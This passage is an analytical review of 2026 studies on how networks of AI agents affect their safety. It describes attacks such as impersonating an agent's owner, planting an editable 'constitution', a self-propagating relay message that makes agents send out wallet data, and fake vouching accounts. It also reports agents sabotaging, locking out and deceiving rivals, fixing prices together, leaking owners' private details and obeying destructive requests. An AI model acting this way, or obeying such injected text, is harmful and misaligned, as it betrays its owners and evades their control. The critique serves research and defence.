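The 19.95% comes from *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a model a person's profile and asked it to write messages for particular purposes, such as negotiating with a landlord or applying for a loan. Each profile came with about 46 tasks, and the model wrote five versions of each message. The score is the share of the person's sensitive facts that the model revealed at least once in a message where they didn't belong. GPT-5 scored 25.08% and GPT-4o scored 14.82%, which average exactly 19.95%. A third OpenAI model in the same table, o3, scored 38.51%, and including it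 would raise the average to 26.1%.

This score depends heavily on how many messages the model writes. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40, and with five versions of each message the figure reached 25.1%. Because GPT-5 wrote each message from a fresh prompt, the increase came from having more chances to reveal facts, not from becoming less careful.

Priyanshu and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the 45.3%. Their judge labels posts and replies, so the figure is presumably the share of those that leaked private information, not the share of a person's facts that were revealed. For example, an agent that mentioned its owner's employer in every post, and nothing else about its owner, would leak in 100% of its posts but reveal about 1% of the profile.

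The tests also differ in other ways. Mireshghallah and colleagues labeled in advance which facts each task called for and dropped the doubtful cases. The simulated network had no such labels for its communities. The 45.3% figure covers "OpenAI models", including smaller ones such as GPT-5-nano, while the 19.95% figure covers only GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Although both tests use the same ten profiles, their percentages are not comparable.

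The live simulation shows how much the choice of figure matters.

| | Live network | Frozen network |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once | Hundreds each day | One |
| Models | Three from OpenAI | Five from OpenAI, two from Google |
| Owners' profiles | 2,533, newly generated | Ten, from CIMemories |
| Planted leaks | None | None to one per community |
| Reported leakage | About 2.2% of posts and replies | 45.3% for OpenAI models |

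The live part is much closer to a real social network, and its leak rate was only about a twentieth of the frozen part's. One could compare 2.2% with 19.95% and claim that being around other agents makes an agent nine times safer, and that comparison would be no worse than the one in the abstract. The paper doesn't explain the gap between its two parts. The planted posts may contribute, and so may the CIMemories profiles, which each contain about 147 facts and are built around events such as infidelity or a lost licence.

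A fair baseline would use the same agents, profiles, tools and judge, and ask each agent to write posts for an empty forum. Some better-matched research suggests that interaction increases leaks. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) reports more leakage in PrivacyLens-Live, a live version of an existing privacy test, than in single-turn testing. It is therefore plausible that agents leak more overall on agent-only networks, but the jump from 19.95% to 45.3% doesn't measure how much more.

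### Whether leaks became more common over time

One of the study's research questions is whether agents that would keep a secret in isolation start to disclose it after "sustained community participation". Priyanshu and colleagues call this a ratchet and say they found strong evidence for it. They also cite the theorem by Wang and colleagues as a guarantee that safety erodes.

The main chart shows the cumulative number of leaks, which climbs steadily to about 2,500 over the 25 days. Like the curve of toxic replies on Chirper.ai, this total would rise even if the agents never changed, so a trend would be visible only in the daily leak rate.

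The paper doesn't give daily rates, but according to the project page, the total grew "linearly", which means that the number of leaks per day stayed about the same, at roughly 100. If the daily number had risen evenly from 50 to 150, the total would still have reached 2,500 on the last day, but it would have been 875 after 12 days instead of 1,200, and the line would have curved upwards. So unless the agents posted much less as the month went on, the chart suggests a constant rate of leaks per post, which is, if anything, evidence against the ratchet.

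The 12.8% figure isn't evidence of accumulation over time either, although Priyanshu and colleagues present it under that heading. It compares replies that follow a leak with replies that follow a message without one. Both kinds of reply can occur on any day, so even a real effect would be an immediate reaction to the thread.

A third argument comes from the frozen runs, where Priyanshu and colleagues write that leakage generally increased with the number of tool calls and that several models approached or exceeded 50–60% by 50 calls. The chart they refer to shows total leaks by model, with and without the privacy instruction, so it doesn't show how leakage changed between 10 and 50 calls.

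The percentage's denominator is also unclear. If the figure is the share of runs with at least one leak, it will be higher for longer runs because they contain more posts. If it is the share of posts containing a leak, a rise would be more interesting, but it could still reflect what agents do at different stages of a visit, such as reading first and joining personal threads later. Because 50 tool calls make up one long session, they can show whether an agent gets careless during a visit, but not what happens to it over weeks.

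Sharma and colleagues show that total leakage can be misleading, because it can keep rising even as an agent leaks less on each turn. They used the CIMemories profiles in two-agent conversations and measured leaks turn by turn. For one Qwen model, total leakage was about three times as high in six-turn conversations as in one-turn conversations. But within the six-turn conversations, the model's leak rate peaked at about 4.6% on the second turn and fell to about 1.3% by the sixth. Part of the decline may be that the agent had already said what was relevant. For another Qwen model, total leakage was no higher after six turns than after one.

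Priyanshu and colleagues have made their code and data public, so other researchers could examine whether agents' behavior in the live simulation changed over time in more detail than the paper does. They could compare each agent's first session with its fifth, within the same community, and read the memory files to see whether agents had written down that sharing personal details was acceptable. The published study doesn't test the agents again outside the network, so it doesn't show whether anything they picked up there would have affected how they behaved with their owners.

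## Tests with researchers' own agents and posts on live systems

The most direct way to find out whether a network makes agents less safe is to test some agents in private, leave them on the network for a few weeks and then repeat the tests. Researchers could do this with their own agents, because they have the persona files and memories and decide when the model changes. No published study appears to have done so. Several teams have put their own agents on Moltbook or on private networks, or written posts to see how other people's agents react. They have found many ways agents can go wrong when they interact, but have learned very little about whether agents get worse over time.

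### Thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* describes 13 OpenClaw agents that a Columbia University team ran on the live site in spring 2026. A timer woke each agent about every 20 minutes for a week, which gave roughly 400 visits per agent. On every visit, the agents followed the same checklist: answer replies, read the 25 newest posts, comment, upvote, and post if they had something to add.

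One agent kept OpenClaw's default files and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four others had a new persona file, four ran on a different model, and four had extra operating rules. The rules gave an agent either high or low autonomy, and either let it keep its memory or required it to start afresh each time.

| What the team varied | Agents | Words per post or comment | Communities used |
|---|---|---|---|
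| Nothing | Control | 92 | 8 |
| Persona file | Oracle, Explainer, Contrarian, Mirror | 9 to 261 | 4 to 9 |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.4, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96 to 216 | 1 to 6 |
| Rules and memory | Maverick, Sentinel, Drifter, Ghost | 66 to 93 | 4 to 11 |

The persona file had the largest effect. Oracle, whose file told it to speak rarely, averaged nine words, and Contrarian used phrases of disagreement three times as often as the control. Agents can be expected to follow a style instruction, but these differences also lasted through a week of interaction with strangers.

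The operating rules had weaker and stranger effects. Ghost's rules told it to keep replies short and to think carefully before joining new communities, but it wrote the longest texts of the four rule-based agents and posted in more communities than any of the other twelve. The researchers suggest this happened because an agent without memory forms no habits. Chance could also explain it, since they ran only one agent per setting and can't know how much two agents with Ghost's settings would have differed.

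The wake-up prompts also varied. The control and persona agents received a prompt to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", the rule-based agents received one to follow their operating rules, and the model agents received neither. All four model agents disagreed more often than the control, and all four rule-based agents disagreed less often. Differences in the prompts could explain this pattern. Only the comparison between the persona agents and the control avoids this problem.

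None of these measures concerns safety. The two cautious agents had a rule against following instructions in other agents' posts, but the team didn't test it by sending them any. More worryingly, OpenClaw's default persona file includes an instruction to keep private things private, and all four replacement files omit it, although the agents' separate operating rules still forbade leaking private data. An owner who swaps in a more entertaining persona could delete a safety rule in the same way, before the agent reads any posts.

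The researchers report only averages for the whole week, although each agent made four hundred visits, enough to look for a trend. They also tried to stop the agents from editing their own persona files. Such edits are one of the main ways an agent could change lastingly, and the researchers propose allowing them in a later study.

### False advice on a private copy of Moltbook

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closer to a before-and-after test in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*. They built MissClaw, a private replica of Moltbook, and had OpenClaw agents read posts there that contained false claims about software security, financial decisions and academic references.

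The team followed each claim through three steps. First, the agent read it during a scheduled wake-up, when an owner would not be watching. Then the agent might save it to its notes. Finally, the researchers gave the agent a task on the same subject, either in the session where it had read the posts or in a fresh one, where only saved material could influence it.

In the same session, the posts misled the agents up to 61% of the time. Routine note-saving carried false claims into long-term memory at rates of up to 91%, and those claims misled the agents in fresh sessions up to 76% of the time. These are the highest figures from any condition, so they don't describe a typical visit. The 61% and 76% figures come from different experiments, so the gap between them doesn't show that claims become more persuasive once stored.

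Apparent agreement among other accounts misled the agents more than any other social cue, much as the conformity theory would predict. When the team also hid the false posts among harmless ones and let OpenClaw trim the agent's context as it normally does, some of the claims still reached later sessions.

This is good evidence that a visit to a social network can leave a lasting change in an agent, but the change is a false belief stored in a file, which isn't quite the same as a loss of safety. An assistant that recommends an insecure program because strangers praised it may do its owner real harm, but it isn't necessarily more willing to write malware or reveal a diary. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether their agents became more willing to do such things. They also used the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026. The newer memory design labels notes by origin, which is meant to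 counter this way of introducing false beliefs.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested whether agents keep secrets and obey limits, though without a fixed set of tests. In February 2026 they ran six OpenClaw agents on two Discord chat servers. Four used the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had persistent memory, email and free use of the command line on its own virtual machine. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

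The paper presents eleven case studies. In one, a researcher asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to keep a password secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After some prodding, it wiped its whole local email setup and reported success, but the email remained on the mail provider's server. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out its owner's social security number, but when the researcher asked for the full email containing it, Jarvis disclosed the number along with bank and medical details.

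In a third case, the outcome depended on how much context the agent had. A researcher took the display name of Ash's owner in a channel where Ash was already suspicious, and Ash detected that the account's ID was wrong. When the researcher did the same in a new private channel, Ash accepted the researcher as its owner and deleted its own memory and persona files.

In most of these cases a human applied the pressure, so the attacks might have worked equally well on an agent that had never interacted with another. Two episodes are more informative about contact between agents. In the first, a researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" for the server. The text was in a web document that the researcher could edit, and Ash saved the link in its memory. The researcher later got Ash to remove people from the server and try to talk other agents into shutting down by editing the document.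 Ash also passed the link to another agent unprompted. A human wrote the harmful rules, but the episode shows that a bad instruction can persist in one agent's memory and be passed to another.

In the other episode, contact with another agent made an agent more careful. A different researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the two agents discussed the requests, Doug warned that they looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira said it would stop complying. The research team could not find this new policy in Mira's memory files, so it may have lasted no longer than the conversation.

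The case studies by Shapira and colleagues show that these attacks can work, but not how often. Estimating a success rate requires knowing how many times people tried, and the researchers did not document every failed attempt. They state that they did not set out to estimate rates. Several of them had tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one found the private-channel trick.

The paper also describes five attacks that failed. On the project's website, Shapira and colleagues count ten vulnerabilities and six "safety behaviors", but these counts don't give a failure rate because the researchers chose which episodes to write up. The one figure that looks like a rate also depends on the researcher's choices. Ash refused to act on the constitution about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instruction after each refusal, and Ash always gave in eventually.

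The cases can't show a trend either. In the dated logs, the agents resisted some attacks on 3 February and others on 10 February, and attacks succeeded throughout. Even a clear rise in successful attacks could reflect what the researchers had learned rather than a change in the agents. For example, in the last case, on 19 February, a researcher reused the impersonation trick from nine days earlier to get Ash to email its entire contact list a false accusation against a named person.

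The project may still hold better evidence than the paper presents. *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), an interactive log of three of the agents, records 707 edits to their text files over 22 days, including 71 to long-term memory. If other researchers can reconstruct an early and a late copy of those files, they could load each into the same model and compare its responses to the same risky requests.

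### More than a hundred agents at Microsoft

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a larger, longer-running population of more than 100 agents, each acting for a human. The agents shared an internal platform with a forum, private messages, a marketplace and votes. They ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, woke every few minutes, and had built up weeks of history before the tests.

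One attack began with a single message presented as a relay game. Its instructions were to send back private data about the wallet of the agent's owner, pick another agent and pass the instructions on. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their activity limits.

In another test, the attacker got one agent to post a false warning that a second agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to support it. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, though the agent that posted the warning wrote 108 of them. Some agents invented further evidence, and one that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes.

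The attacker also used three fake accounts that vouched for one another in a made-up audit. Many agents complied, and one added text from the attacker to its own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation. The text stays there until someone removes it. In a fourth test, an agent that didn't know the attacker's purpose coaxed another into revealing its owner's medical schedule and disability accommodation.

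Microsoft Research argues that none of these attacks can be reproduced by testing agents in isolation. This is true of the relay as a whole, since a message can't spread with only one agent. But each step of the relay is one agent obeying one stranger, which a researcher can test by sending the same message to an agent that has never been on a network. If that agent obeys just as readily, the network has multiplied the damage from an existing weakness without making any agent less safe. The false warning is better evidence of a social effect, because agents embellished it as support grew, but Microsoft doesn't report how the same agents treated an unsupported accusation.

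Microsoft contrasts these results with those from its earlier simulated marketplace, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection. On the network, "even frontier models like GPT-5 struggled". The two tests differed in model and attacks as well as setting, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the network.

The agents had weeks of history, so Microsoft could have tested the effect of long participation by sending the same attacks to veterans and newcomers, but it reports no such comparison. The changes over time that it does report point towards greater safety. After the attacks prompted discussion, one agent wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before, and some new agents adopted the norm before anyone had attacked them. Microsoft gives no counts here either, and the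 older agents may have remembered the earlier attacks. Still, this is a plausible example of agents learning caution from one another, and some evidence against the view that contact between agents only makes them less safe.

### Posts aimed at other people's agents

Moltbook's public record doesn't show what agents do elsewhere after reading a post. *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes how the security company Zenity Labs tried to measure this by publishing posts that linked to a harmless page of its own and logging the visitors. In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 different internet addresses in over 70 countries.

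So posts on Moltbook can set off actions outside it on a considerable scale. Zenity didn't know how many agents had seen the posts, so the share that responded to them is unknown. Internet addresses are also an imperfect count of agents. Two agents on one home network usually share an address, and since anyone can read Moltbook, some visitors may have been people or search-engine crawlers.

Opening a harmless page is not unsafe in itself, and many owners want an agent that follows interesting links. An agent that opens a page may still refuse a dangerous instruction on it. Zenity Labs also tested draft posts on its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 and Claude models and read a stored copy of the feed with one post replaced. The agents largely ignored simple prompt injections and skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam, but Zenity gives no figures for these trials.

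Failure-First, a research programme on how AI systems fail in interactive settings, got almost no response on the same site. Over two weeks in February 2026, it published nine posts about AI safety in six communities to test whether agents would take up a new term, "decorative constraints", for safety rules that look protective but do little. The posts received no upvotes and 20 comments, 18 of them spam. One of the two real replies developed the idea at length, but the term did not spread further.

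Failure-First's *A Natural Laboratory* aims to use its posting experiments to test whether agents that read about a manipulation technique become better at resisting it, or whether the exposure weakens their own constraints. The nine posts can't settle the question either way, because they reached hardly any agents.

Zenity's observations help explain the lack of readers. When spam was heavy, an ordinary post in the main forum stayed among the 15 newest for less than a minute. An agent that checked that list every 30 minutes would have about a three-in-four chance of missing all nine of nine such posts. Failure-First posted in several communities, some of them probably slower, so its posts may have stayed visible longer. Zenity overcame the problem by posting repeatedly from many accounts and upvoting its own posts. Differences in exposure probably explain more of the contrast between the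 two campaigns than differences in how easily agents change.

Failure-First also listed a "Constraint Degradation Study" for March 2026, which would follow agents over time to see whether exposure to safety-critical content shifts their language. A shift in language would not necessarily mean the agents had become less safe, so the study would also need to test what they do.

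## Simulated towns, debates and shared computer systems

In a simulation, unlike on Moltbook, researchers can choose which other agents theirs will meet. They can run a model among copies of itself, among rival models or alone, and compare the results. Several teams did this in 2026 without a social feed, using a simulated town, debates about public policy, and a computer that several agents shared. Other agents made a model behave worse in some of these experiments and better in others.

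### A town with ten residents

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town with more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station. Ten agents live there for 15 days. Each has a job, such as risk researcher or conflict mediator, and keeps a record of events, a diary and notes on its relationships. Agents can talk, publish, vote on laws and pay each other in credits. They need credits to recharge their energy, and an agent dies if its energy reaches zero.

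The agents can also punch each other, steal and set buildings on fire. The rules forbid all three, but the prompt gives agents reasons to break them. It lists punching and intimidation among the ways to satisfy an agent's need for influence, just before a statement that violence is criminal. The arson tool's description reserves it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which is close to an invitation to role-play. The researchers included these tools to create moral dilemmas. A model's crime rate in the town therefore reflects its behavior in a game that includes crime as an option, and may not predict what it would do with an owner's real files.

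The team ran five worlds that differed only in the models the agents ran on. Four used a single model each, and the fifth mixed two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini agents. The table gives the share of each model's actions that counted as violations.

| Model | In its own world | In the mixed world | What happened in its own world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% | All ten agents survived |
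| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | All died within 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.44% | All died within about 4 days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% | All ten agents survived |

Akkil and colleagues call this pattern "normative drift", meaning that an agent's alignment depends partly on its own model and partly on the norms of the agents around it. Claude's rate rose in mixed-model groups, while Grok's and Gemini's fell. The table compares averages over whole runs, so it can show that the rates differed between runs but not whether they drifted during a run.

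The researchers work for Emergence AI, which sells agent systems and so has an interest in showing that tests of single models are not enough. The company's blog post, *Emergence World*, goes further than the paper. It suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers and concludes that future AI systems need formally verified safety architectures, although it also says that its findings are not causal claims about the models. The post describes the Claude agents as peaceful "in isolation", but each of them lived with nine other agents. The study compared two kinds of group and included no agent that lived alone.

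### Three acts by one agent

Claude's rise from 0% to 0.04% comes from three violations in 8,168 actions, all by Kade, one of the two Claude agents. Flora, a Gemini agent, had been setting fires since the fourth day, and by the tenth it had burned Kade's home and the shared library twice each. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole credits from it twice. A threat isn't among the three offences the paper says it counts, so by that definition Claude's total should be two.

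Kade's retaliation against an arsonist is weak evidence that it had adopted the town's norms. If it had, it would probably have robbed other agents too, but it committed no other violations during the run. Its job description also told it to take risks that other agents avoid. Nobody burned its home in the Claude world, so we don't know whether it would have retaliated there. Researchers could find out by adding a single arsonist to a town of Claude agents.

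The 8,168 actions also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Actions within one world are not independent, because a single fire can provoke several thefts and change what everyone does for days. Only the worlds are independent, and the published comparison includes one of each kind. Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and found that the general character of each world stayed the same while the numbers varied. But they give figures for only one representative run per world, and they don't report whether Claude agents broke any rules in the other mixed runs.

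Grok's tenfold drop is much larger. The researchers think the law-abiding majority restrained it, but there are other possible explanations. In the Grok world, violence spread through retaliation. Blackbox punched Anchor within hours of the start, Anchor hit back at once, and about an hour later Flora robbed Anchor. All three ran on Grok there, but in the mixed world only Blackbox did, so it may have met fewer agents that would hit back.

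The agents' jobs also differed between the two worlds. Grok agents held all ten jobs in their own world but only three in the mixed one. There, a Gemini agent was the conflict mediator, a job whose instructions recommend "physical confrontations". A fairer comparison would keep the job and the model the same and change only the neighbours. Agents that shared a model also behaved very differently, which the averages don't show. In the mixed world, one Grok agent, Blackbox, committed nine of Grok's ten violations, and two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of Gemini's 219.

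Claude's results for deception show the opposite pattern. Agents in the Claude world told neighbours that they had run out of credits and were about to shut down, when they still had some. The researchers confirmed 18 of these lies from the credit records, more than in any other world. They confirmed 12 deceptions in the mixed world, none by Claude agents. The mixed world's two Claude agents are too few to show that mixed company made Claude either more honest or more violent.

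### Whether the towns got worse with time

Fifteen days is long for an experiment of this kind, so the daily figures could reveal a trend. In the Gemini world, the number of crimes per day stayed about the same. An automatic classifier flagged 37 actions per day before 6 April and about 80 per day from then on, but it also flagged failed attempts and diary entries about earlier crimes, and there are more earlier crimes to write about as time goes on.

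In the mixed world, crimes rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have started restraining themselves. Emergence AI mentions a simpler reason, that seven of the ten agents had died. (The company reports 352 crimes in this world and the paper reports 237, without any explanation of the difference.) The researchers also write that each world's outcome was essentially settled within the first week, which fits an early effect of the model and its neighbours better than slow corruption.

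The Claude world is a possible exception. The classifier flagged no deception there between 29 March and 6 April, then 29 instances between 7 and 14 April. These came from about six episodes, because a lie told to five neighbours counts as five instances. Eleven of the 29 belonged to experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how others would react. If six episodes fell at random over the 17 dates, all six would land in the last eight dates about 1% of the time.

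So agents in that world may really have become less honest as the days passed. Credits may also have become scarcer, which would have made false pleas more useful, or one agent may have thought of the trick and others copied it. If they copied it, the six episodes were not independent and the 1% figure is too low. Researchers could check by repeating the Claude world, preferably with some runs in which credits never run short.

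### Debates with and without other agents

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) compared agents in a group with agents on their own, which the town simulation did not do. Ten agents running on the same model debated subsidies for electric cars. In the main version, five agents had personas strongly in favour, such as a climate scientist who sees subsidies as a moral necessity, and five had personas strongly against. In each of 20 rounds, every agent read what the others had written, wrote a new statement and answered six survey questions. The answers gave it a position between −1 (against) and 1 (in favour).

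In the control version, agents with the same personas answered the same survey 20 times and saw their own earlier answers, but read nothing from other agents.

| Model | Stayed on its side, alone | Stayed on its side, in debate | Average movement, alone | Average movement, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 97% | 0.08 | 0.24 |
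| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 90% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 60% | 0.26 | 0.51 |

Debate had almost no effect on GPT-4.1 but a large effect on Claude Opus 5. By the end, 40 per cent of the Opus agents no longer held their original side. Half of these had switched sides, and the rest had presumably ended exactly in the middle. But Opus agents also moved by 0.26 when they were alone, half as far as in debate, so other agents did not cause all of the change.

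In a version with milder personas, Opus agents converged whether or not they debated. The spread of their opinions fell from 0.47 to 0.16 over 20 rounds of debate, and to 0.14 when they read nothing from each other. Without this control, the debate could have seemed to cause the agreement. GPT-4.1 agents with the same personas moved further apart when alone, from 0.47 to 0.60, and debate kept them closer together.

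Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues point out that the agents in their control neither interacted nor wrote statements. Writing an argument might change an agent's position even if nobody replies, so the control doesn't isolate the effect of interaction. The team also ran only three to five debates per model, and both issues it reports on concern economic policy. However, the differences between models mostly persisted when the team doubled the number of agents and rounds.

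### Values that barely moved

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026), a much larger study, found little change over repeated conversations. It used 1,238 personas created from answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll about beliefs and priorities. Each persona had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular and one from concern with security to self-expression. Agents talked in pairs about topics such as retirement ages and water limits for farmers, and each had about six conversations. After every conversation, a summary went into the agent's memory for the next one.

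A model judge then estimated each agent's values from what it had said. Under the stricter of two scoring rules, 1.9% of GPT-4o agents had drifted from their early position by the end, compared with 3.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4% for the small open model Gemma 4 E4B. But only 44% of GPT-4o and Gemini agents, and 32% of Gemma agents, had expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations.

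Most of the mismatch between the agents' assigned and final values was there at the start. A researcher who compared only those two sets of values would find that most agents had "changed", and might well blame the conversations. The same mistake is possible on Moltbook, where *MoltNet* found that profiles barely predicted what agents wrote even on their first day.

The low drift figures are less reliable than they look, because the study's design favours stability. The prompt told agents that "values are deeply ingrained and require time" to change. The judge rated an agent's first two conversations and its whole history, which included those two, in a single answer. If an agent changed its views in the last of six conversations, the earlier ones could easily outweigh that change. A better test would have the judge rate the first two conversations and the last two in separate requests, then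 compare the ratings.

The judge was also unreliable. On a sample of 40 conversations, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A second model the team considered as judge scored only 0.10. Atif and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as approximate and rely on the contrast between the large early failure and the small later change.

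### Why holding an opinion is only a proxy for safety

Neither study tested whether agents refuse dangerous requests or keep secrets. The question of car subsidies has no safe or unsafe answer. An Opus agent that moves to the middle after reading nine other agents' arguments may be responding sensibly to evidence, and a GPT-4.1 agent that never moves may be ignoring that evidence.

The experiments would be informative about safety if agents that give in to others on subsidies also gave in when urged to publish a password. As with the conformity experiments described earlier, it is not known whether they would, because a model's training against harmful acts may withstand pressure better than its opinions do.

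Atif and colleagues cite research by Shen, Clark and Mitra which found that models' stated values often differ from their choices in concrete situations. An agent could say in every survey that privacy matters and still include its owner's address in a post.

### Conflicting orders on a shared computer

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that measured agents' actions instead of their opinions. The researchers told three agents running on the same Claude model to translate the same program on a shared computer into another programming language, but gave each agent a different target language. None of the agents knew at first that the others existed. The researchers let them work for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

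Every model tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged each other's work, locked each other out of the system and disguised what they were doing. Some runs ended when one agent won by force, and others when all but one gave up. Others ended in a truce, in which all the agents agreed to a solution and often apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to decide. Some runs never settled.

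With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't settle within the four hours. Each model faced the same situation in 120 separate runs, which makes this comparison far more reliable than one between single worlds.

The 98% describes only how the runs ended, though. In some Mythos runs, an agent locked the others out before reversing this and negotiating. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action faster and are not necessarily better at coordinating. For the owner of a shared system, a truce after an hour of sabotage is much better than no truce, but the sabotage could still be expensive.

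Agents in these runs also behaved better over time. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, so an experiment that stopped after a few minutes would have recorded the hostility and missed many of the truces. The agents improved because they worked out that their rivals had conflicting orders and were not malicious. Anthropic doesn't report testing whether agents that had made peace once would do so faster the next time.

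It is also unclear how much of the hostility depended on other agents being present. The researchers could test this by replacing the two rivals with an ordinary program that keeps undoing the agent's work. If the agent fought the program just as hard, the cause would be obstruction in general, and the other agents would matter mainly because they fight back.

### Groups of similar agents

Agents that run on the same model often make the same choice without influencing one another. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. The conformity theory discussed earlier describes agents that follow a majority they can see, but these agents were copies of one model in nearly the same situation, with no majority to follow. If a thousand agents on a social network publish the same bad advice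 within an hour, they may have copied each other or they may all run on the same model, and the two causes could look identical.

Similar agents can also begin to collude. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no way to talk, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public list. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* reports that conformity and collusion-like coordination often arose in repeated trials, and that safeguards on individual agents did not prevent them.

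Discussion can make a group's judgement worse too. In one test, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but other facts, each known to only one agent, favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running on Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, but groups running on other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. The agents either didn't mention what only they knew or didn't press the point once the others seemed to agree on an option.

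This matters for safety if only one agent knows about a danger. An agent that notices a popular tool stealing passwords might keep quiet when everyone else recommends it. But these groups were choosing candidates and investments, and an agent might speak up more readily about an obvious danger.

A study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog compared the ethical behaviour of groups and single agents. The researchers built an AI consultancy and an AI software team, in which agents with different roles worked towards a common goal. The teams' solutions were more effective but less ethical than a single agent's. One possible reason is that an agent that handles only one part of a plan may not see that the whole plan harms somebody. Moltbook agents rarely share a task in this way, so the result applies more directly to companies that run teams of agents.

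### Good and bad colleagues

*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of how other agents affect an agent's safety behaviour. In a simulated workplace, an agent running on OpenClaw carried out 210 office tasks, each with some opportunity to cause harm. The researchers kept the task fixed and changed the agent's surroundings. Its colleagues, also agents, could warn it against risky requests, encourage it to skip approvals and share restricted information, or do neither. Its supervisor and its stored memories also came in good, neutral and bad versions.

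Replacing good colleagues with bad ones raised the rate of unauthorised disclosure by 21 percentage points, of destructive actions by 48 and of deliberately poor work by 34. All three rates rose in all six models. When everything was neutral, the agents did something unsafe in 26.7% of tasks. Good colleagues lowered this rate from 25.2% to 12.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus and from 25.7% to 14.3% for DeepSeek V3.2, so other agents' warnings can prevent a lot of harm.

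Good colleagues were not a reliable defence, however. When the supervisor was pushing for unsafe shortcuts, good colleagues reduced the overall rate of unsafe behaviour by only 6 points, and only three of the six models improved. When the agent had hostile memories, adding both a supportive supervisor and good colleagues raised the rate by 14.5 points, with increases in all six models. Luo and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

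The models also differed greatly in how easily other agents could make them behave unsafely. A bad supervisor raised the unsafe rate of Tencent's HY-3 from 12.9% to 21.4%, but that of GPT-5.2 from 30.0% to 74.8%. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* also found differences between models. Telling a model that it was another agent's manager, rather than its equal, led to high levels of coercion in every model except Anthropic's. This also made models more likely to suspect a test, which is a problem for all simulated settings because an agent that suspects a test may behave differently than it would in real use.

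*Workerville* measures an immediate effect. Each task was a single episode, and Luo and colleagues wrote the agent's "memories" in advance. They acknowledge that this set-up can't reproduce relationships that develop over time. The agent's bad colleagues also encouraged unsafe acts directly, which is stronger pressure than an agent would get from reading a forum where others behave carelessly.

Despite these differences in design, the experiments all show that interacting with other agents has no fixed effect on an agent. In *Workerville*, bad colleagues made all six models less safe, and good ones made some of them safer. Grok agents broke far fewer rules among other models than among themselves. The same debate shifted Claude Opus 5's position but barely changed GPT-4.1's. Predicting how a network would affect a particular agent therefore requires knowing both its model and how the agents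 it meets behave. On Moltbook, owners know their agent's model but have little control over the behavior of the agents it meets.

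## What accumulated context, memory and training do to safety

Researchers have tested, mostly outside social networks, how an agent's safety changes as updates build up in its context, saved notes, persona file and weights, with mixed results. Models became safer after a run of ordinary tasks in one session, but lessons saved from ordinary tasks made them less safe.

### Longer sessions and safer answers

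Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, tested whether an agent's response to a harmful request depends on how late in a session the request comes. They wrote 400 harmful requests for 16 simulated settings, including a bank account, an email inbox and a hospital portal. Each request asked the agent to misuse its tools, for example to commit fraud. Before each request, the agent completed between 0 and 20 ordinary tasks in the same setting, such as checking a balance. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the agent then carried out the harmful request or tried to.

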